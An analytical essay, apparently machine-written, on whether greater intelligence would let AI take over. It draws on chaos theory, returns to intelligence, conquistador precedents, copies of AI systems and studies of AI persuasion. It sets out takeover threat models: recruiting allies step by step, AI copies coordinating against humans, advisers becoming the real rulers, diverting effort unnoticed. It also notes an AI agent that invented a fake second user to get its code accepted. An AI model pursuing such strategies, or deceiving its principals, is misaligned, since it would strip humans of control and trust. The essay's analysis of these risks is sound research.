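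Systems in which errors grow like this are called chaotic. The weather is the usual example, and day-by-day forecasts of it fail after about two weeks. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case for the research group AI Impacts. A ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers, each with a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres and at least $L$ = 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball is off its expected line by a small distance $d$, it meets the curved surface at an angle that is off by at least $d/R$. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed to the next bumper, it is off line by at least

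$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the error is just over a centimetre after three bounces and about 6 centimetres after four, by which point nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next bumper. A launcher accurate to the width of an atom is a million times better, but its error still reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. Even a superintelligence could not really improve on that, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position is fixed more exactly.

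People nevertheless become very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and shoot it up ramps that score well and return it to the flippers. They let the ball spend as little time as possible in the part of the table where nobody can predict its path.

The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a similar argument against relying on chaos for protection. If unpredictability made planning hopeless, humans couldn't plan either, yet they can. Chaotic systems can also sometimes be controlled, and the essay gives an example of this. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings about wildly, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Chaos would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth finding and there were no way to avoid or control the chaos that was left, and nobody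 has shown that either is true.

### Are people like pinballs?

Even a vastly more intelligent system could only sometimes predict human behaviour far ahead. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reports that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour occur in humans at every scale, from molecules to societies, and that some human behaviour is predictable long in advance. A coup might depend on whether one colonel answers the telephone, and no amount of intelligence would reveal that a year ahead. It is much easier to predict that the colonel's soldiers will expect their pay on the same day every month.

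Institutions are often predictable because people have designed them to correct errors. When a guard falls ill, another takes the shift, whereas nothing corrects the path of a pinball. Anyone planning against an institution can use its payrolls, rotas and software-update schedules to predict what it will do.

Defenders can make themselves harder to predict by choosing at random, which takes little effort and works against any opponent. Suppose a guard rolls a die each night to decide which of three corridors to watch, and an intruder has to go through one of them. The intruder gets caught a third of the time, however intelligent it is, unless it can see the guard or tamper with the die.

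A system also only needs to predict better than its opponents. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a brief improvement in the Channel weather. German forecasters, who had few observations from the Atlantic, didn't expect it, and several German commanders were away from their posts when the invasion began. Neither side could have forecast the weather for August. Likewise, if one side can see five steps ahead and the other fifteen, the ten extra steps in the calculation above could decide a contest that ends at step twelve, but neither side could see to the end of one that lasts fifty.

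An agent needs less foresight if it can correct its course as it goes. The unpredictability of chaotic systems is therefore a better defence against a sudden seizure of power than against a slow accumulation of it, just as luck matters more in one hand of cards than over many.

### Planes and pilots

Even when nothing is chaotic, more intelligence can be useless because something else is in short supply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could do for the world if all goes well. Economists call the extra output from one more unit of something its marginal return. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking about a task's returns to intelligence in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with the task and how soon.

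He named five things that can hold intelligence back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system.
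- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.**

A small formula shows what happens when one input runs ahead of the others. Let $I$ be intelligence and $K$ be everything else the work needs, such as laboratories and machines, and suppose that output is

$$Y = \frac{2KI}{K+I}$$

With $K$ and $I$ both at 1, output is 1. Ten times the intelligence raises it to 1.82, and unlimited intelligence would raise it only to 2. When $I$ is 10, doubling it raises output to 1.90, but doubling $K$, the laboratories and machines, raises output to 3.33. The numbers are only an illustration, but limited returns to intelligence may be less reassuring than they seem, because an agent with plenty of intelligence and little else has a lot to gain from acquiring other people's resources.

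Amodei still expects more intelligence to be worth a lot in biology. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that it would produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Perhaps one discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some also come surprisingly late. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

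Amodei is very sceptical, however, that even this country could fit a century of progress into one year, because too many experiments would have to work first time. Better ideas can shorten some experiments. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. The number of patients a trial needs generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Amodei adds that limits that are rigid at first may loosen later, for instance if an AI invents a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

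These are guesses, as Amodei says, and they concern an AI that obeys the law. An AI that broke the law could ignore the rules on clinical trials and much else in his fourth category. But it would face a different human constraint, because people would try to shut it down, which they don't usually do to a cancer laboratory.

### Does strategy repay more thinking?

A takeover would presumably need strategy as well as science, and extra intelligence might help less with strategy. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), distinguish work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a bridge design or software, from plans that they can judge only after years, such as a company's strategy for the next decade. They expect AI to be superb at the first kind. For the second, they think the world is so unpredictable that a brilliant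 planner would do little better than a competent one.

Barak and Edelman again use weather forecasting as an analogy. A large computer simulation predicts the next few days' weather much better than a rule of thumb. Its forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until they are no better than the seasonal average, which anybody can look up. They think intricate long-range plans in business and politics lose their value in the same way.

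They also point out that people will have AI too, so the contest that matters is between an AI with long-term aims of its own and humans who use AI tools for programming, engineering and security. If extra intelligence adds little to long-range planning, and both sides have excellent tools for everything else, neither has an overwhelming lead.

Barak and Edelman support the argument with scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Male doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

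That is weak evidence, because medical schools select for exam results and electorates don't. The gap may reflect how people enter each job more than what makes them good at it. Other figures in the same data point the opposite way, with executives' scores rising with the size of their firm. They averaged 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees and 0.6 in firms with 25 to 249. None of the figures covers intelligence beyond the human range.

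The weather argument is better, but it mainly counts against a system that plans fifty moves ahead. A system that revised its plans every hour would only need to be good at the short-range work at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. One reader objected that an AI would need to find only one effective strategy that humans couldn't understand. Barak and Edelman's point about human tools is more useful, provided that the tools are nearly as capable as the attacker and keep doing what their users intend.

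### How much room is left above people?

The usual reply to all these limits is that bounded doesn't mean small, which was the point of Yudkowsky's comparison with the supernova. The ceiling on performance is low for predicting bouncing pinballs, but the last few years have shown that in Go it was well above the best humans. So knowing that a ceiling exists is of little use until someone works out where it is for a particular task.

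Everyone's brain weighs roughly three pounds, runs on about 20 watts and has much the same design, yet a few people make mathematical discoveries that most couldn't follow after years of study. If small variations on one design make that much difference, it would be odd if the best existing human brain were close to the best possible mind. This is a good argument that cognitive ability can go much higher, but it is less informative about what the extra ability would achieve.

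Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is about how much a mind could learn from very little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. After about seven weeks, astronomers have recorded 4,194,304 of these signals, which form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional world. Another picture arrives every ten years, and by the third, physicists have worked out most of that world's laws of motion.

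The alien senders are slow and rather dim. Humanity learns their psychology, persuades them to give it access to their internet, and breaks into their computers. It then tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes half a billion years for humanity but only three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky grants that such inference has a theoretical limit, since one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he argues that human scientists, even Einstein, have fallen far short of that limit.

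The story works as a warning against assuming that humans have learned everything they can from their data, and Amodei's CRISPR example, in which the missing ingredient for 25 years was an idea, supports it. The story is much less helpful as a guide to a conflict. Its humans think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, whereas Amodei's geniuses have a speed advantage of 10 to 100 times. The humans also read the aliens' research papers, so they learn a lot from experiments the aliens have done. Physical laws are also unusually easy to infer from a small sample, because they are the same everywhere. A clever enough mind might derive the laws of motion from a few pictures, but it would still have to look up facts such as which officer is on duty tonight.

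### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

In 2026 some people in AI safety argued over whether Amodei, who runs a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI, really believes in superintelligence. The critic who raised the question used "believing" to mean expecting that intelligence well beyond the human level is practical to build and would bring much more power to steer the world. The critic expected such a system to achieve things that look like magic, such as building advanced molecular machines, far sooner than people would think possible. Amodei's prediction of a century of medical progress in a decade seemed modest by comparison.

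Others replied that millions of copies of something smarter than a Nobel laureate are obviously a superintelligence. They have a good case by Bostrom's definition. One suggested the critic should instead have said that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact.

Dario Amodei says that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". In an interview he contrasted chess and Go, where he thinks the ceiling is extremely high, with the real world, where he sees many other limits. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at problems such as curing diseases. A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion page about his essay, objected that he gives no argument for progress stopping at the level of the best humans.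 The objection is fair if he thinks progress will stop there, but his claim about returns doesn't depend on that, because intelligence could keep rising while its effects on medicine levelled off.

Low returns to intelligence in medicine also don't imply that humanity is safe, as Amodei recognises. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he imagines 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere, thinking ten times as fast as people in other countries. He writes that they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. Some object that AI systems would have no bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or build robots. They could also get people to work for them, since people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

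Amodei and his critic disagree about how much a mind gains by going far beyond genius, but they agree that enough fast geniuses might be able to take over. If they are right, diminishing returns above the human level wouldn't refute premise 3, because the system might gain enough of an advantage to win before the returns ran out.

### Theorems and test tubes

AI's record in 2026 fits the idea that intelligence produces results faster in some fields than in others. Most of the examples Genewein and colleagues give of what costly AI runs can now achieve come from mathematics and computing. Besides the fluid-flow proof and the Linux flaws, they include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, a proof of a conjecture about how much quantum computers can speed up calculations, and faster methods for multiplying grids of numbers. The only medical example is a system in which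 AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and pit their hypotheses against one another in tournaments.

In all of these successes, a computer can test the answer. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a machine check every step, so an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again without waiting for anyone. Computers can't test a new use for a drug this way. Choosing an existing drug saves time because researchers already know a good deal about its safety, but somebody still has to give it to patients with the new disease and see whether they get better.

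The list is a poor measure of how big the difference is. Genewein and colleagues chose striking examples, and AI companies have put a lot of effort into famous mathematical problems. Medical successes also take time to confirm. If an AI designed an excellent drug this spring, proving that it works might take years, so a count of finished results in 2026 would miss it.

Even in a field that depends on experiments, AI can sometimes make progress without waiting for new ones. Where people have already done the slow experiments, a more intelligent system can make progress at the speed of a computer. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. It succeeded where decades of physical modelling had struggled, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it.

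The activities a takeover might involve differ in the same way. An attacker can rehearse a break-in thousands of times on its own copy of the target software, learning within seconds whether each attempt worked, but it has no copy of a government to practise on.

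## How intelligence has turned into power

Nobody has seen a conflict between AI and humanity, so anyone predicting how one would go has to look for precedents. Introductions to AI risk often start with how humans came to dominate the other apes.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and mice

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people could lose their supremacy to much more intelligent machines if they build them, as gorillas did to humans. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas happened to give rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we [humans] deign to allow", according to Russell, quoted in a Cato Institute review of his book *Human Compatible*.

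*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the "second species argument". In this argument, humans control what happens to chimpanzees, mostly because of their intelligence rather than their strength. Chimpanzees should have thought hard before building humans, if they had been able to choose, and humans should think equally hard before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, so he isn't assuming that whoever has more of it gets their way.

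In 2021 the philosopher Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. But he calls the species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to mice. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that elephants don't rule gnats. A large gap in intelligence usually brings no control, so either humans crossed some threshold that other animals haven't, or much of human power came from something besides intelligence.

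Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train an AI system and what to connect it to. He leaves open whether they will choose well.

Gorillas also were never in a contest with humans in the sense of premise 3. People hunted them and cleared their forests for farmland, and the gorillas didn't know there was anything to organise against. Their fate shows what can happen to a species that doesn't understand its situation, but it is weaker evidence about humans facing AI, since humans have discussed the danger for years and own the data centres.

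### Modern brains and stone tools

Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but people began farming only about 12,000 years ago and have had steam engines for about three centuries. This long delay is odd if intelligence brings control. Innate intelligence also can't explain why a modern army would quickly destroy a medieval one, since human brains can't have changed much since the Middle Ages.

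Early humans were already more powerful than chimpanzees, though critics sometimes take their argument too far and deny this. Hunter-gatherers reached Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, and probably helped wipe out many of the large animals they found there, whereas chimpanzees have never left Africa. But those hunters depended on spears, clothing, fire and a great deal of inherited knowledge about where to find food.

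People cope badly without such knowledge. Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution, thinks a single human with no education or help would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate plenty of nardoo, a local fern, but had apparently not learned how to prepare it safely.

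Grace makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of the people who lived between Alice's time and his. Banks and the internet also let him coordinate better, and with far more people than Alice ever met.

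A toy model shows why keeping knowledge can matter more than inventing it. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of the useful knowledge it inherits and adds an amount $a$ of its own. The stock of knowledge eventually settles at

$$K = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

If $a$ is 1, the stock levels off at 2 in a species that keeps half of what it inherits, at 10 in one that keeps 90%, and at 100 in one that keeps 99%. Making every individual twice as inventive doubles the stock, while cutting the losses from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten.

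One reply is that culture itself depends on intelligence. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua had the same home and teachers as the boy but never learned to speak. In the model, intelligence affects both how much a generation invents and how much it can learn from its parents, so a modest improvement in learning could explain an enormous difference in power.

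The long delay is also consistent with this reply. With $r$ at 99.9%, the stock takes nearly 700 generations, or about 17,000 years, to get halfway to its ceiling, so a species could have had all the intelligence it needed and still have looked unimpressive for most of its history.

So the history of our species supports a version of premise 2 in which intelligence brings power by letting a group build up knowledge and cooperate. An AI system wouldn't have to wait 17,000 years, because it can read what people have written down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo humans at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. She notes that some of what people inherit isn't written anywhere, such as habits they copy from one another or the know-how built into a factory. A system would also need people to let it use what it knew. A person's power today varies enormously depending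 on whether they have a job, a vote or people who listen to them, and people could deny all of these to an AI.

Grace also warns against comparing one clever machine with the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. Nobody should expect a system only somewhat smarter than a person to produce better weapons than 100,000 people can. Grace allows an exception for work that depends on the few most able people. If no human can solve a certain mathematical problem, humanity can't solve it either, so a machine slightly better than the best mathematician would overtake everyone at once. AI's recent run of proofs fits this exception quite well, but most of the work of building an arsenal doesn't depend on a few exceptional people.

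### Clever people and clever countries

Clever people do not seem to have far more power than others, as they should if intelligence readily turned into power. According to figures Grace cites, someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Elected politicians are somewhat cleverer than average. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, has never been a major force in the world.

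Income is an imperfect measure of how well people get what they want, since many intelligent people prefer research to better-paid work. Yudkowsky objects, more seriously, that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to reveal much. Grace doubts that they are so alike. The best and worst human chess players differ by about 2,000 Elo points, while by one rough guess an amateur is only 400 to 2,800 points better than someone moving at random. Computers took about forty years to get from amateur level to world champion. But champions have practised for many thousands of hours, so the spread in chess reflects differences in training as well as in intelligence. Yudkowsky could therefore still be right, but that wouldn't show how much power a bigger gap in intelligence would bring.

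The economist Garett Jones has argued that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with its success. Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, cites Jones and explains the difference by saying that much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire.

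The national figures need caution. Some countries' averages come from small or unrepresentative samples. Better schooling, nutrition and health also raise test scores, so the correlation may be due as much to wealth raising scores as to the reverse. We would also expect a stronger correlation between nations than between individuals even if nobody's intelligence benefited anyone else, because luck has a large effect on one person's income but mostly cancels out in an average over millions. To show a benefit to others, Jones needs evidence that an extra IQ point goes with a bigger rise in income between countries than between people in the same country.

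Patel thinks power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust to get lots of people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and the government gives its president great authority. Patel suspects games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people, because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and little else.

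He is surely right that nobody can seize this kind of power by thinking alone. But people do acquire authority, and it isn't obvious that intelligence plays only a minor part in that. One commenter asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If every serious candidate is already fairly clever, other qualities will decide who wins, and intelligence will look less important than it is.

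Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink the world. Grace questions the assumption that an advantage in intelligence eventually outweighs any disadvantage in resources. How soon it could do so, and how worrying Patel's scenario would be, depend on growth rates. Suppose human-run businesses start with 100 times as much capital as automated ones and grow by 5% a year. The automated businesses would need 99 years to catch up if they grew by 10% a year, and about 13 if they grew by 50%. Even then, Grace points out, the profits would normally go to the AI's owners rather than the AI.

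### Three small armies

In the early sixteenth century, a few hundred Europeans at a time overthrew or coerced states with millions of inhabitants. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses three of these campaigns to argue that a small force with modest advantages can sometimes conquer much larger ones. He is responding to the view that an AI could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined.

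| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1519–21 | From 1532 | 1506–13 |
| European troops | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technology | Steel, horses and guns against people who had none | The same | Better ships, but enemies also had guns |
| Disease | Smallpox during the war | An epidemic before he arrived | No advantage |
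| Local divisions | Cities that resented Aztec rule | A civil war | Rivalries between states |
| Outcome | Took the capital and the empire | Took the empire, after decades of rebellions | Took strategic ports |

Technology mattered a lot in the Americas. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, call the fighting in Mexico and Peru deeply unequal, because the defenders had never faced handguns or steel weapons. In Asia the Portuguese met opponents who had both. They judge that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal Empire in India the way Pizarro's men brought down the Incas. Warships and artillery-proof fortresses let Europeans take and keep places on the coast, but not whole empires. Afonso was also less successful than Kokotajlo suggests, since he failed in 1513 to capture Aden, which he wanted in order to close the Red Sea to his rivals.

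Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered but doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. Many of Cortés's men even swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good.

The role of disease is harder to judge. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says smallpox contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance. When a reader objected that disease was the main cause of the American conquests, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers happen "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the period. He may have withdrawn it too quickly, since an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and helped start the civil war Pizarro found when he arrived. In Mexico, though,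 Cortés had entered the capital and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox spread through the country, and the disease killed his allies too. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* points out that South Asians had the same immunity as the Portuguese, so disease can't explain how Afonso took his ports. But the Portuguese in Asia lacked the conquistadors' advantage in disease and most of their advantage in weapons, so comparing the two conquests can't show how much each advantage mattered.

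The evidence is clearest about local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors alongside his 1,000 Spaniards. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), says the conquest would have been impossible without them. The city-state of Tlaxcallan, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, first fought the Spaniards, then gave them soldiers, food, refuge and knowledge of how the Aztecs fought. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reports that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. According to the news outlet ICT, Restall himself attributes the Aztecs' defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. The political scientist Jason Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution*.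 He considers military innovations insignificant before the Industrial Revolution, and argues that Europeans expanded by relying on local allies and, above all, by deferring to any non-Western state that was too strong to fight.

None of these explanations is that Europeans were more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which he attributes mainly to experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. The Incas had never dealt with anything similar. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world, and Kokotajlo can only suggest that superior intelligence might make up for that lack.

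The conquests are therefore weak evidence for premise 2. They are much better evidence against one reason for rejecting premise 3, the claim that a side starting with hardly any resources must lose. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes a military takeover as a process of convincing people to obey you. The attacker beats one rival, recruits the losers and uses them against the next. Nine doublings turn 500 soldiers into 256,000. The process is also fragile, because the attacker has to survive every step. If each of the nine steps has an 80% chance of success, the whole sequence has only about a 13% chance. Cortés nearly lost everything when the people of Tenochtitlan rose against him and drove his army out with heavy losses.

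This also complicates Patel's account of power. Authority and trust protect a government against a clever outsider only until the outsider gains control of them, as the conquistadors did. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo imagines a modern equivalent in which humans with AI advisers defeat other humans, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

Native leaders could reasonably choose to help the Spaniards. Carballo explains that a victorious city in Mexico normally taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion alone. The leaders who joined the Spaniards expected a similar arrangement, but the Spanish empire sought direct control. The Tlaxcaltecs did better than most and kept some autonomy for the rest of the century. People who made a deal with an AI would have even less evidence about what it would do after it won, though they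 could learn from what happened to Cortés's allies.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Much of the evidence so far concerns individual humans, who can't do several things that software can. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. An AI can take in several books in seconds. It can think faster on faster hardware, follow more lines of thought at once on more hardware, and move to another computer. Its owner can copy it with everything it has learned, pause the copies and restart them when needed. Identical copies can also pool their experience directly, for example by averaging the adjustments that training would make to each copy.

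Von Neumann could work on only one project at a time, and his skills died with him. A company with an AI system of his ability could run as many copies as it could afford. In the toy model of culture, copying raises $r$ to 100%, so the stock of knowledge can grow without limit. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that cultural evolution would eventually be much faster among superintelligent systems than among people, who have to compress what they know into speech and writing that others must then decode.

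The same paper mentions some drawbacks. Analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital, and digital systems need to convert signals whenever they interact with the physical world. Watching a recording of someone else's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make them. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that slow communication helps people because it forces them to form deep, simplified models of the world and of one another, which a machine with a fast connection may never need to develop.

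Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that AI systems with these advantages could win without being superintelligent. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so once a company has trained the first system that can do whatever a person can do from a computer, it can use the same machines to run many copies. For instance, if training took $10^{30}$ operations in a year and one copy used $3 \times 10^{21}$ a year, the company could run about 330 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, based on a forecasting model by Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

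The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less hardware, so their number could grow into the billions. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the last decade continue for another ten years, effective computing power will grow ten-billion-fold, enough to run more AIs than there are people for every AI that can run today. Karnofsky compares the situation to a planet full of skilled humans who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet, and he thinks we would be right to worry about them.

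His estimate of several hundred million is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers can train the system with a hundredth of the computing power, but each copy needs as much to run as before, the computers used for training can run only a few million copies. Copies also need electricity and buildings that somebody else owns at first. In the formula for limited returns in the previous section, adding copies raises $I$ but not $K$, the laboratories and machines.

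Grace asks what all these copies would be doing. If people set them to write software and answer customers, they could put towards a takeover only the effort they could divert unnoticed. Copies of one system may also share its weaknesses. Every copy of KataGo could be beaten with the same ring of stones, whereas soldiers differ enough that a trick that fools one won't fool a whole army.

Much of Karnofsky's argument depends on his open assumption that the AIs would coordinate against humanity. Critics often reply that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can dominate. He answers that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs on every side share an interest in defeating people. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. A hundred million copies that people could trust would strengthen humanity's side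 as much as the same number of hostile copies would strengthen the AIs' side.

### A species or a technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison between AI and a rival species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they place AI alongside electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without gaining control of it. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they criticise utopian and dystopian visions of AI for sharing "a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species".

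They argue that humans owe their power to technology rather than biology. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their ancestors before farming, but far more control over their surroundings, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so a fair comparison would set an AI system against people who also have AI, not against unaided human brains. On this view, chimpanzees are a poor precedent because they never had human technology.

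In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding argues that if everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more electricity. People could then improve these machines, but many already run at 15–40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even brilliant engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice. Vinding finds it hard to see how an AI that took control of existing technology would be vastly more capable than the humans who already use it.

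But efficiency is a bad guide to military power. A guided missile may burn its fuel no more efficiently than an unguided one, but it is far more likely to hit its target. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about where human power comes from also doesn't show that people will keep it. Technology can pass to others, as when Asian rulers adopted European guns. And unlike electricity, AI can pursue a plan against the people in its way, as one AI agent did when it invented a second user to get its code accepted on GitHub.

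Their point that people will have AI too is the stronger one, provided the AI keeps working for them. Grace expects an independent AI to have only a small advantage over a person with an equally capable AI tool in large, slow tasks. Someone making a big financial decision loses almost nothing by using a calculator instead of doing the sums mentally. The delay from using a tool matters more in fast exchanges. A security team that had to approve each of its AI's moves would be at a serious disadvantage against a break-in that lasted a few minutes, but not in a dispute that took months to settle.

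## How AI compares with people at persuasion, negotiation and forecasting

Cortés won in Mexico largely by recruiting allies, making deals with them and judging what rival leaders would do. Language models can attempt all three in words, and researchers have compared them with people on small, controlled versions of each task. Persuasion matters most for premise 3, because a system that started without money, guns or legal authority could gain their use by persuading the people who have them.

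### Debating champions against chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with very good human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for around 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

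The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the policies by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
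| Best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points in most of these comparisons and by nearly 14 in the last one. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The researchers also estimated each crowd worker's and debater's effect separately, and none was larger than the AI's.

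For the coaching, 43 debaters returned and spent eight hours using a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

Restricting the AI to human message length and speed made much more difference, eliminating its lead over the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims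 did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from how quickly it writes and how much information it can draw on than from a deep grasp of human psychology. It is still an advantage that people can't train themselves to match.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had given a different explanation. In that experiment, AI did better than people who could earn a bonus for steering others towards particular quiz answers, partly because of its emphatic wording. In the 2026 trials, the AI still did better than the humans, although it used fewer emphatic words than they did.

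Older results were much more mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled a small number of studies and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Differences in the model, conversation design and topic explained most of the variation between studies. AI's advantage is therefore well established only for leading models in fairly long text chats with strangers.

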